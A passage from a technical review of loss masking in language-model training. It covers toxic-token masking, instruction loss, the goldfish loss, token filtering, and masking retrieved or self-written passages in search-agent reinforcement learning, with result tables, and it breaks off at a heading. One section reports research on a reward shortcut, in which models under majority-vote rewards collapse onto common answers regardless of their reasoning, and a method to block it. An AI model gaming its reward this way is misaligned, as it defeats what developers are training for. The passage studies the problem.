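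Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model pretrained on data filtered for toxicity. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing some documents with 212 million tokens of Reddit text that had failed the filter. A classifier rated 34 million of these tokens as definitely toxic and 81 million as possibly toxic. The masked variant masked the loss on both groups. The unlikelihood variant penalised only the definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, so the two variants differ in more than the loss function.

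The researchers measured generation by scoring the toxicity of the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. They measured understanding by training a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's last-layer vectors, to separate toxic comments from others. Both variants produced higher probe scores and less toxic output than ordinary training on the same Reddit text. Training on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve the probe scores, so the gain came from exposure to toxic text. Both variants also kept the best trade-off between probe scores and output toxicity after a further round of instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses).

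Masking didn't completely remove the effect on generation. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, more toxic text improved the masked model's probe scores but also made its output more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training. The unlikelihood variant had a different drawback, since it made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's vectors, but not that the model would act on it, for example by declining to continue an abusive conversation.

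### Facts about people the model doesn't name

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained on the answers alone and treated the authors' names as high-risk tokens. They then asked the model the questions, and GPT-4o judged its responses. The table gives percentages of responses.

| Training | Contains an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
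|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary loss on the whole answer | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The untrained model scores so high on names because it copies them from the questions. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the model trained with masked names began "She is best known for", although no loss had directly discouraged it from writing her name. One likely reason is that its targets included pronouns but never names. Training that makes pronouns more probable at the start of a sentence makes other words, including names, less probable there. So a token's probability can change during training even if its mask value is 0.

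Masking the names lowered the rate of fully correct answers by 7.4 points, but the model still learned many facts. The loss trained it to predict those facts given the name, and the test questions typically supply the name. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to use a masked token as a cue, but not that it can produce the token when it isn't given. Testing that would require questions such as which author writes chick lit about women's issues and personal growth, and Wang and colleagues don't report a separate score for such questions.

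### Adding the instruction to the loss

The text most often masked in supervised fine-tuning is the user's instruction. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models with and without that mask. Their main experiments used Llama 2 7B and seven datasets, four of which are shown in the table. AlpacaEval is the percentage of responses that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and the last two columns give the average score on 18 standard language tasks.

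| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval, response loss | AlpacaEval, loss on both | 18 tasks, response loss | 18 tasks, loss on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 48.8 | 49.6 |

The paper's headline gain of over 100% is a rise in win rate from 4.4% to 9.8%, so the model still lost about nine in ten comparisons. The average score across the 18 tasks rose on all seven datasets, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

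Computing loss on the instructions too helped most when instructions were long and responses short. One dataset of scientific text had instructions 24.7 times as long as its responses, so masking the instructions leaves only about 4% of the tokens as targets. Models trained on it gained more than models trained on Tülu V2, where instructions are about half as long as responses. Shi and colleagues also drew samples of different sizes from Tülu V2, keeping instructions about 10 times as long as responses, and found larger gains with fewer examples.

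They attribute both patterns to overfitting, which is more likely when a model has few response tokens to learn from. On LIMA, training with the extra loss raised the average loss on training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 and lowered it on new responses from 1.32 to 1.17, as expected if the model overfit less. But LIMA is also the dataset where the AlpacaEval score didn't improve, so predicting new responses better doesn't guarantee that a judge will prefer the model's own responses.

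### Weighting prompt tokens

A loss mask gives each token a weight of either 0 or 1. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt tokens one weight and response tokens another, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. They paired five base models with three datasets and tested 35 weight combinations on each of the 15 pairings, training 525 models in total. The usual setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for responses, never had the best average over five benchmarks. A weight of 1 for both, as in Shi and colleagues' method, was best in one pairing.

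The best combination of weights beat the usual one by an average relative gain of 6.55%. But the best was chosen from 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which it was then compared with a single fixed setting, so some gain would appear even if the weights made no difference. The gain was below 5% for nine of the 15 pairings. For the other six it was above 10%, which is harder to explain by chance. When Chatterjee and colleagues kept the chosen weights and trained the models further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, an average gain of 2.44% remained.

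Their results support training on prompts less strongly than they suggest. The best prompt weight was above 0 in 43 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark they looked at. It was 0 in the other 32 (43%), although only five of the 35 weight settings (14%) had a prompt weight of 0. Mistral 7B trained on Tülu V2 did best with the prompt fully masked, so its 1.57% gain came from reducing the response weight alone. That only rescales the loss, which many optimisers largely cancel out, so a gain of that size could be noise.

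The 2024 finding that loss on prompts helps mainly when responses are short is now in doubt. Chatterjee and colleagues report that Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) agreed with Shi and colleagues on this finding, but in Chatterjee and colleagues' own data, higher prompt weights went with longer responses relative to prompts. However, the rank correlation was 0.5 over three datasets, which is the smallest positive value possible with three points. The effect of dataset size is also unclear. The average best prompt weight was lowest for the largest dataset, at 0.20, but almost the same for the other two, at 0.36 and 0.35, although one was about 50 times the size of the other.

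Chatterjee and colleagues also found that after training on responses alone, the models gave training prompts a lower probability than before, while the probability of the responses barely changed for most models. Training only on the prompts in Tülu V2 improved the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Learning to write instructions can therefore help a model follow them, which is one reason to consider training on other text that developers usually mask, such as tool output.

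Several papers from 2026 keep the prompt masked and vary the loss weights of the response tokens. *PriFT* (2026) lists five such methods, and *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) writes its general loss as a weighted sum over response tokens only. One of the five, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. The toy token "60", which has a probability of 0.05 without the hint, would get a twentieth of its normal weight, so the model would learn least from the step it didn't already know. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that this kind of weighting steadily concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. These methods do not settle whether the loss should include prompt tokens.

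### Masking scattered tokens to prevent copying

The goldfish loss uses a mask to stop a model from reciting its training data. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024), the mask excludes about one token in $k$ from the loss, often with $k=4$, but leaves the whole text in the context. When the model later tries to recite a passage, it has to guess each token that was masked. After a wrong guess, it predicts the remaining tokens from text that no longer matches the original.

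Small chances of error at each token add up quickly over a long passage. Suppose the model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 and each masked token 0.95. Hans and colleagues calculate that it would recite 256 tokens correctly 77.4% of the time if no tokens were masked, and 1.06% of the time if one in three were.

The mask has to be the same each time the passage appears. If a document appeared 50 times with a new random mask each time and $k=4$, each token would be a target about 37 times, and the model could learn all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a hash, a fixed but random-looking number, from the preceding tokens (13 in their main setting) and mask the next token if the number is below $1/k$, so the same 13 tokens always lead to the same decision. In their comparison, though, random masks prevented copying almost as well.

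In an extreme test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. It memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Wikipedia sequences, each repeated 50 times, mixed with 20 billion tokens of other text. With $k$ at 3 or 4, the model reproduced these sequences about as poorly as a model that had not been trained on them. Its departures from the original text occurred at a masked token 77.6% of the time with $k=3$ and 81.4% with $k=4$, which supports the proposed mechanism.

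The model still learned what the articles said. Its continuations scored 75% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that hadn't trained on the articles. An attacker who already had a document could often tell that it was in the training data. With $k=4$, the stronger of two tests identified 88.5% of training documents at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 99.75% after ordinary training.

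Hans and colleagues left open whether the method would work for larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that it worked for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, using $k=2$. Exact copying fell to about the level for text outside the training set, with a small rise for the largest model. That model had probably memorised some of the masked tokens during its original pretraining, and masking can't remove what a model has already learned.

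*Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models pretrained with the goldfish loss, identifies a weakness in how the loss handles near-duplicates. The loss chooses which tokens to mask by hashing the preceding 50 tokens, so changing one word in a copy of a passage can change the mask over the next 50 positions. With $k=4$, about three quarters of the tokens masked there in the original would become targets in the copy. With a shorter hash window, the change would affect fewer positions, but the model would also fail to learn some common phrases.

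Some methods reduce copying without the special training that the goldfish loss requires. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) reports that its method, applied to an already trained model, reduced copying about as much as the goldfish loss did and predicted text better than goldfish models with $k$ set to 3 or 4.

The amount of copying a test finds depends on where in the passage the prompt starts and what the test counts as copying. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) repeated book passages 128 times in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Given the first 50 tokens, the model recited the next 8,000 perfectly for 248 of 500 passages. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started further into the passage. If a test starts mid-passage, low recall could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the mask.

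Exact matching can also miss near-copies. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn, and it produced questions and answers very close to its fine-tuning data. In one case, only the answer options and a few other details differed. That pair scored 0.99 on similarity in meaning but 0.70 on string similarity, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorisation. The researchers estimate that string matching undercounts such copies at least tenfold. This matters for the goldfish loss, which makes a model change a few words in a passage.

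### Knowing masked text when it is absent

In most of these experiments, either the masked text was in the prompt during testing or the model was trained to write most of the text. Rathi and Radford come closer to testing what a model knows when the text is absent in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models during pretraining by filtering individual tokens in two ways. One masks medical tokens from the loss, and the other also replaces them with a placeholder so the model never reads them. Rathi and Radford warn that masking alone might let a model develop useful representations of the medical text.

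A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Deleting whole documents had the same effect as training with about 30 times less compute. Rathi and Radford note that this measure favours loss masking because masking acts directly on the prediction of medical tokens, so they also gave the models medical exam questions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of questions.

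They also found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This weakens the argument that a model must read risky text to handle it safely. However, recognising a medical question may be easier than recognising an insult, and earlier studies they cite found that removing toxic text made models harder to train to respond well to such text.

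The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Reproducing | Using when present | Knowing when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, toxicity | toxicity of new text, not copying | probe scores on toxic comments | not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, names | how often names appear | answers to questions that contain the name | facts that were targets, not the masked names |
| Shi and colleagues | overlap with training responses, not instructions | following new instructions | not measured for the instructions |
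| Chatterjee and colleagues | probability of training prompts | following new instructions | not measured for the prompts |
| Hans and colleagues | word-for-word continuation | not measured | paraphrases of text that was mostly unmasked |
| Rathi and Radford | prediction of medical text | not measured | medical exam questions |

A direct test would put a fact only in masked tokens, train the model on unmasked text that follows from the fact, and then ask for the fact without showing the passage. For example, a masked sentence could state that an author's mother was a counsellor, and the unmasked text could describe a childhood full of talk about patients. The loss would reward the model for connecting the profession to the childhood, but it would contain no term for predicting the profession from the author's name. A correct answer would show that a model can learn a fact from masked text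 without being directly trained to write it.

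## Masking retrieved passages and passages the model wrote itself

During training, a search agent reads thousands of passages whose tokens are all excluded from the loss. Jin and colleagues mask these passages in Search-R1, their method for training search agents, because the text comes from outside the model. When they removed the mask, the average score fell by 8.8 points for one model and 4.1 for another. Other researchers have masked text that the model writes itself, with mixed results.

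### Search-R1's loop and the reason for its mask

Search-R1's prompt tells the model to reason first and then either write a search query or give its final answer. When the model finishes a query, a program pauses it, sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model answers or has taken four actions. If an action contains neither a query nor an answer, the program adds a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that the action was wrong and that the model should rethink. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

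In one sample question, the task is to name the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A model trained without search wrongly identifies the singer as Beyoncé and answers Houston. The Search-R1 model searches for the perfume and retrieves text linking it to Britney Spears, then searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. It runs a third search, on McComb, before giving the right answer.

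Jin and colleagues say that training on the passages can cause "unintended learning dynamics". The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives a more exact reason. Let $\mu(d\mid q)$ be the probability that the search engine returns passage $d$ for query $q$. The log-probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ is then

$$\log P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{model's tokens}}\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})+\sum_j\log\mu(d_j\mid q_j).$$

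The second sum doesn't depend on the model's weights $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of the expected reward therefore has terms for the model's reasoning, queries and answer, but none for the passages. The mask gives exactly this gradient, and without the mask the computed gradient would incorrectly include terms for the passages.

If retrieved passages aren't masked, a successful rollout trains the model to recite them, and a failed one makes them less probable, even if every passage was accurate and the model misread them. These passages can have a large effect on training because they can contain tokens the model would rarely generate. The gradient on a token's logit scales with one minus the token's probability, which is 0.99 for a name with a probability of 0.01 but only 0.10 for a token at 0.90. The model's own tokens usually have high probabilities, so their gradients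 tend to be smaller. Passage tokens can also be about as numerous as the model's own, since Search-R1 allows up to 500 tokens for a response and another 500 for retrieved content.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the same mask in *PiCA* for a search agent that also earns rewards for individual steps. They say the mask is meant to let gradients pass only through the model's own policy. But as with masked hints, gradients from later tokens still reach the passages' internal vectors, and the loss still scores the model's restatements of the passages, such as its sentence that Britney Spears was born in McComb.

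### Training with and without the mask

Jin and colleagues ran the comparison on two Qwen2.5 base models, which had no instruction tuning. They trained the models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm related to GRPO that takes its baseline from a second model trained to predict the reward. The training questions came from NQ and HotpotQA, and the search engine used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

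| Test questions | 7B, mask | 7B, no mask | 3B, mask | 3B, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.0 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Average | 43.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 26.2 |

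The 7B model did better with the mask on all seven datasets. The 3B model did slightly worse with the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, although Jin and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent. The Bamboogle difference is probably two questions, since the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 125.

Training without the mask still helped the 7B model considerably. It averaged 34.3, compared with 30.4 for an instruction-tuned model of the same size that received retrieved passages but no search training. At 3B, the model trained without the mask scored 26.2 and the equivalent baseline scored 27.0, so removing the mask eliminated the advantage of training.

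Jin and colleagues report that their training curves show larger improvements and steadier training with the mask. The final scores may partly reflect this difference in stability. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and when a run diverged, they went back to the latest stable one. If this happened to an unmasked run, its lower score could come from less useful training as well as from the effect of training on the passage tokens.

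Training can still be unstable when retrieved passages are masked. When Jin and colleagues used GRPO instead of PPO with the passages masked, training converged faster, but the reward eventually collapsed. The 7B base model averaged 35.0 with GRPO, close to the 34.3 it reached under PPO without the mask, so for this model the choice of algorithm mattered almost as much as the mask. The difference between the algorithms was much smaller for the other three models they compared, and GRPO scored slightly higher with all three.

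Masked passages still affect training because the model reads them. The 7B model averaged 37.5 with one passage per search, 43.1 with three, and 40.0 with five. The five-passage run improved fastest at first, but its reward later declined and became less stable. Jin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant passages taught the model to make less use of what it retrieved. If so, the passages changed the model's behaviour even though none of their tokens were targets.

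### With the search engine removed

Jin and colleagues tested their search agents with the search engine available, so the scores don't show what the agents had learned about the world. Removing the engine would test this. The natural control is the 7B model they trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions without search, which averaged 27.6. If the search-trained model scored higher than that without the engine, reading passages during training had taught it something useful. A lower score would suggest that it had learned to look things up instead of recalling them.

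Researchers should run this test on the unmasked model too. Its loss trained it to reproduce the passages from successful rollouts, so it may have stored more facts than the masked model. Masking could therefore raise the score with the search engine but lower it without one, and Jin and colleagues' ablation can't rule this out.

Kakkar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with database tools, though they didn't train a version without the mask. Training with masked tool output helped the model much less when it worked without the tools than with them, which suggests that a model trained with masked passages would also keep little of the benefit without them. But the output of a database query is often specific to one question, whereas a Wikipedia passage can contain facts that help with many.

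### When the model writes the passages

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the search engine from training. Its prompt is nearly the same as Search-R1's, except that the model must write the search results itself. The model produces its reasoning, queries, passages and answer in one continuous response, using only the information stored in its weights. The reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

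With this method, the instruction-tuned Llama models outscored the best Search-R1 versions of the same models, which used Google during testing. On six sets of questions, the 3B model averaged 35.2 and the 8B model 43.1, compared with 32.6 and 40.4 for Search-R1. But the method did worse than Search-R1 with Qwen2.5, scoring 26.0 at 3B and 30.2 at 7B, compared with 30.9 and 36.2. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference between the families to Llama's better recall of facts.

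The mathematical reason for masking retrieved passages doesn't apply to passages the model wrote itself. The model samples every token in those passages, so each token has a term in the gradient of the expected reward. Masking these tokens leaves out part of the correct gradient.

The training signal lost by masking passages the model wrote itself could be important. Suppose a model writes a correct passage 30% of the time, and answers correctly 90% of the time after a correct passage and 10% after an incorrect one. Its success rate is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34$. If it learned to write correct passages 40% of the time, the rate would rise to 0.42. If it learned to answer perfectly from correct passages, the rate would rise only to 0.37. The mask removes the most direct way to achieve the larger improvement. The passages could still improve if the model learned to write better queries,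 or if training on the rest of the response changed weights that also produce the passages.

Fan and colleagues report that the mask improved the scores of both Llama models when they were trained with GRPO. The 8B model also wrote more queries per response when they trained it with the mask.

### Copying and other explanations

Fan and colleagues suggest that the mask helps because it stops the model from simply copying retrieved information during training, so it has to reason more. They report that models trained with the mask reasoned in more detail.

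The loss still scores any later text that copies from a passage, so the reward encourages copying with or without the mask. In one sample, the 3B model copies even though it was trained with the mask. It writes a passage on the first Nobel Prize in physics, then repeats a sentence from that passage word for word as its reasoning.

A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible. Without the mask, the model may learn to recite particular passages about the training questions, which would help little with new questions.

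The mask might also keep training from damaging the model's knowledge. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when the answer is correct, training also reinforces any false statements before it. In another sample, a Qwen model correctly answers that Philadelphia last won the Super Bowl in 2017. In one passage, it writes that the team hasn't won since 1980 and, in the same sentence, that its last win was in 2017. Without a mask, a rollout like this would train the model to write the contradiction.

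The mask may help simply by giving more weight to the other tokens. Search-R1's loss averages over target tokens, so masking 180 tokens of a 300-token rollout raises the weight of each remaining token from 1/300 to 1/120. If SSRL's loss works the same way, the same mask would give each reasoning and answer token 2.5 times as much weight. Masking the same number of tokens at random would help test this explanation. Liu, He and colleagues used a similar control when masking references to deleted skills, and found that random masks had no benefit.

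### Rewards from a majority vote

The mask had a different effect in most of Fan and colleagues' experiments with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which doesn't require known correct answers. TTRL samples 32 responses to a question, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that agree with it. The table gives averages over the same six sets of questions for instruction-tuned models that wrote their own passages.

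| Model | GRPO, mask | TTRL, no mask | TTRL, mask | Change from the mask under TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 56.1 | 54.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 44.8 | 48.7 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 43.5 | 40.5 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 48.4 | 39.3 | −9.1 |

The large gains over GRPO need a caveat, because TTRL trained on the benchmark questions, without their answers, while GRPO trained on separate questions. Comparing the two TTRL columns is fair, since both versions trained on the same questions.

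Fan and colleagues say that TTRL works slightly better without the mask. With the mask, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.0 to 13.6 points lower on every set, so "slightly" understates the effect on that model. The claim also doesn't fit the 8B Llama model, which did better overall with the mask. More than half of that gain came from MuSiQue, where its score rose from 27.2 to 40.2.

There is little evidence that majority-vote rewards reverse the benefit of masking. Only the 3B Llama model is known to have benefited from the mask under GRPO but not under TTRL, and its TTRL scores with and without the mask differ by just 1.2 points. The mask helped the 8B Llama model under both methods. The Qwen models did better without the mask under TTRL, but the GRPO comparison did not include them, so they might have done better without it there too.

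The GRPO and TTRL runs also differed in more than the reward. GRPO used five rollouts per question, a sampling temperature of 1.0, a penalty for drifting from the reference model and five passes over the data. TTRL used 32 rollouts, a temperature of 0.6, half the learning rate, no penalty and up to 80 passes.

The number of passes may help explain the result. A model that trains on the same question up to 80 times and is then tested on it benefits from learning to write one particular passage about it, which the unmasked loss trains directly. Under GRPO the test questions are new, so reciting old passages should help much less. Training with TTRL on half of the questions and testing on the other half would show whether this explains the benefit of removing the mask.

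The other explanations fit less well. If the mask worked by preventing copying, it should help under TTRL too. If it worked by keeping false statements out of the targets, it should arguably help even more there, because the majority answer can be wrong. However, training on the passages might be safer with 32 rollouts than with five, because the comparison is less noisy.

### A frozen model as the passage writer

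In another experiment, Fan and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model write the passages, while the model in training wrote everything else. They used the passage mask in both conditions, so the main difference was whether training could change the model that wrote the passages.

| Model | Untrained | Trained, writes its own passages | Trained, frozen copy writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
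| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 18.9 |

The untrained scores come from ordinary step-by-step prompting. The last figure for Qwen2.5-7B is recalculated as the average of its six scores because the printed average of 22.6 doesn't match them. With a frozen writer, the reward stagnated or fell sharply after about 100 steps, and the trained models scored close to or below the untrained ones.

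One interpretation is that a model's masked passages improve during training even though they are excluded from the loss. Training on its reasoning, queries and answers changes the weights that also produce the passages. Learning would then carry over to text outside the loss, as it did with the author names in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

But separating the passage writer from the reasoner might also do harm. In tests without training, Fan and colleagues prompted the same model separately for each passage, and it did worse than when it wrote everything in one response with the same number of tokens. An external writer isn't always a problem, though. ZeroSearch, an earlier method, trains agents with passages from a separate language model fine-tuned to imitate a search engine. Its 8B Llama agent scored 41.5 with Google. Researchers could test whether training improves the passages themselves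 by giving the same reader passages from the trained and untrained models and comparing its answers.

### From written passages to a real search engine

Fan and colleagues trained models with passages the models wrote themselves, then tested them with real search results in place of some or all of those passages. This is the reverse of removing the search engine from a Search-R1 agent, because the models get real search results only in the test.

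| Model | Own passages | First passage replaced | Up to three replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Three of the four models improved, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 17.7 points. These models had learned to search and to use passages without seeing a real one during training. A program edited the search results to remove patterns that didn't occur in the training text, which probably helped. The 8B Llama model, which did best with its own passages, got worse with real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that its passages differ too much from a search engine's.

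Real passages mattered most for obscure facts, because training a model to write search results can't supply facts it never learned. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual test, the four models scored between 2.7 and 7.0 with passages they wrote themselves and between 35.0 and 51.0 with real ones.

TTRL models benefited less from real search than GRPO models did. With real search, the unmasked 3B Llama model fell from 56.1 to 54.5 and the unmasked 3B Qwen model from 43.5 to 42.9, while the GRPO-trained versions gained about seven points each. Fan and colleagues say TTRL makes models rely too much on their own knowledge. The TTRL models usually searched only once, often to check an answer they had already chosen. Training on the passages may have contributed to this, but the GRPO models also differed in their rewards and training questions.

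### Evidence copied from masked documents

*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that searches and reasons in a loop, like Search-R1's, and masks the retrieved documents from the loss. Before answering, the agent has to collect the relevant information from all of its searches into an evidence section, keeping the original wording. The loss covers this section, even though its wording comes from the masked documents.

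The same sentence can therefore have a mask value of 0 in the document and 1 in the evidence. Training on it in the document would teach the model to predict what a search engine returns for a query. By the evidence section, the model already has the document in its context, so it learns to select and copy the relevant sentences.

The agent also receives a separate reward for the evidence it writes. A frozen model from a different family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answers the question using only that evidence, and the reward is higher when its answer overlaps more with the correct one. The agent can't do well on this reward by guessing the answer and writing unrelated evidence.

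Zhao and colleagues tested a version of R-Search without the evidence section or its rewards. Averaged over seven question sets, its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 49.2 for a 3B Qwen model and 57.2 for a 7B one. The full method scored 52.4 and 58.6. The evidence step as a whole seems useful, but the comparison removes the text and its rewards together, so it can't show the effect of making the evidence a training target. To measure that, they would have to keep the evidence and its rewards but mask the section from the loss.

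### Masking the final answer

In label-free training, even the model's own answer can be a bad target. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that, like TTRL, reward agreement among a model's responses. These methods often improved accuracy early in training and then made it drop sharply. As accuracy fell, the number of different answers in each batch also fell, and eventually the models gave the same answer to different questions.

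Ye and colleagues blame a shortcut in which a model can raise its reward by making a common answer more probable, whether or not its reasoning supports that answer. Their method, Outcome-Masked GRPO, still computes the reward from the answers but masks the tokens inside the box that marks the answer, so the loss covers only the reasoning and the box's formatting.

They also change each response's reward to the share of sampled answers that match its own, plus 1 if its answer is in a readable box. To estimate that share more reliably, they have the model read pairs of its own responses and give a short answer after each pair. These extra answers count towards the shares, but the model doesn't train on them.

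The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. The last column gives the scores for training with correct answers.

| Model | Majority vote | Outcome-Masked GRPO | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.92 | 31.21 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 43.25 | 43.90 |

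Outcome-Masked GRPO performed nearly as well as training with correct answers, although it beat majority voting by only 0.29 points on the Llama model. Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint for baselines that collapsed late in training, so the table leaves out much of the benefit of avoiding a collapse. The first two columns differ in both the mask and the new rewards, so the table can't be used to separate their effects.

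The mask prevents the simplest version of the shortcut, in which training directly raises the probability of the boxed answer regardless of what precedes it. But a model could still learn to reason towards whatever answer is most common. In the earlier toy example, suppose the model writes "60 + 42 = 102" and then puts 102 in the box. The mask covers only the second 102. The first is part of the reasoning, and once the model has written it, the model is very likely to copy it into the box.

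### Whether authorship should decide the mask

The usual rule is to mask text from outside the model and train on text the model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the expected reward justifies this rule, but only if "wrote" is defined narrowly. A token belongs in that gradient if the current model sampled it during this rollout, in the same context that the update uses.

This definition settles several cases that authorship alone leaves unclear. Setlur and colleagues took solution prefixes from earlier attempts by the model they went on to train, so they were right to mask those prefixes. SSRL's passages also count as outside text when a frozen copy of the model writes them, even though the copy started with the same weights. Responses written with a hint and then trained on without it pass the authorship test but fail the context test, so they need an importance correction.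 Search-R1's sentence telling the model to rethink is also outside text, although it uses the first person. Jin and colleagues define the mask only for generated and retrieved tokens, so it isn't clear whether they mask that sentence.

The narrow rule gives the correct gradient for the reward in use, but that gradient may not be the best update. In Outcome-Masked GRPO, the reward measures agreement but the developer wants correct answers, so following the gradient exactly is part of the problem. In SSRL, the reward under GRPO does measure correctness, yet masking the model's own passages seems to help, probably because a single reward for the whole response is a poor guide to which passages were accurate. R-Search addresses this by rewarding the evidence separately, which makes the evidence a more sensible training target.

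What the model will have to write in normal use also matters. A Search-R1 agent never has to write a passage, so learning to do so would help only if it improved the agent's searches or its knowledge. An SSRL model depends on the passages it writes unless it has a search engine, in which case it only has to write queries and read the results. Fan and colleagues' tests with real search don't compare masked and unmasked training under GRPO, so it is unclear whether the best mask is different for a model that will have a search engine.

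Some methods depart from the authorship rule because they have an additional aim. SLUNG masks tokens according to how risky their content is, and ActObs and ECHO train agents to predict tool output that the rule would mask. Predicting this output can be useful because it teaches the agent about its environment, but the output still doesn't belong in the reward's gradient.

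## Training on tool output instead of masking it

The usual rule is to mask tool output in every kind of training. Verma applies it to supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, arguing that the model didn't write the text and can't control it. In 2026, three groups trained agents on observation tokens, the text that a tool or environment returns, and mostly got better agents. These results are easier to reconcile with the benefit of masking in search training if we distinguish two ways of removing the mask.

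### Two losses on the same tokens

Suppose an agent writes code and runs a test, and the terminal prints "passed" or "failed". Let $h$ be the text before the command, $a$ the command and $o$ the printed word. If the trainer only removes the mask, $o$ gets the same loss as the agent's own words, $-A\log\pi_\theta(o\mid h,a)$, where $A$ is the rollout's advantage. A prediction loss replaces $A$ with a fixed positive weight $\lambda$, giving $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(o\mid h,a)$.

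If one rollout in four passes, the success has a positive advantage and the failures have negative ones. The policy loss therefore makes "passed" more probable after the good code and "failed" less probable after the bad code. The second change is wrong, because the bad code did fail. The prediction loss makes the actual result more probable in both cases. If all four rollouts fail, the policy loss provides no training signal, but the prediction loss still trains the model on four accurate tool outputs.

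Supervised fine-tuning doesn't weight tokens by advantage, so removing the mask on tool output there gives a prediction loss. Verma's objection to reinforcing or suppressing text that the model didn't choose is a good argument against training on tool output with an advantage-weighted loss, but a weaker one against training on it with a prediction loss.

The prediction loss is still a separate objective from the reward. The trained agent never has to write tool output, so learning to predict it can improve the agent's actions only through the weights that both tasks share.

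### Fine-tuning on commands and their results

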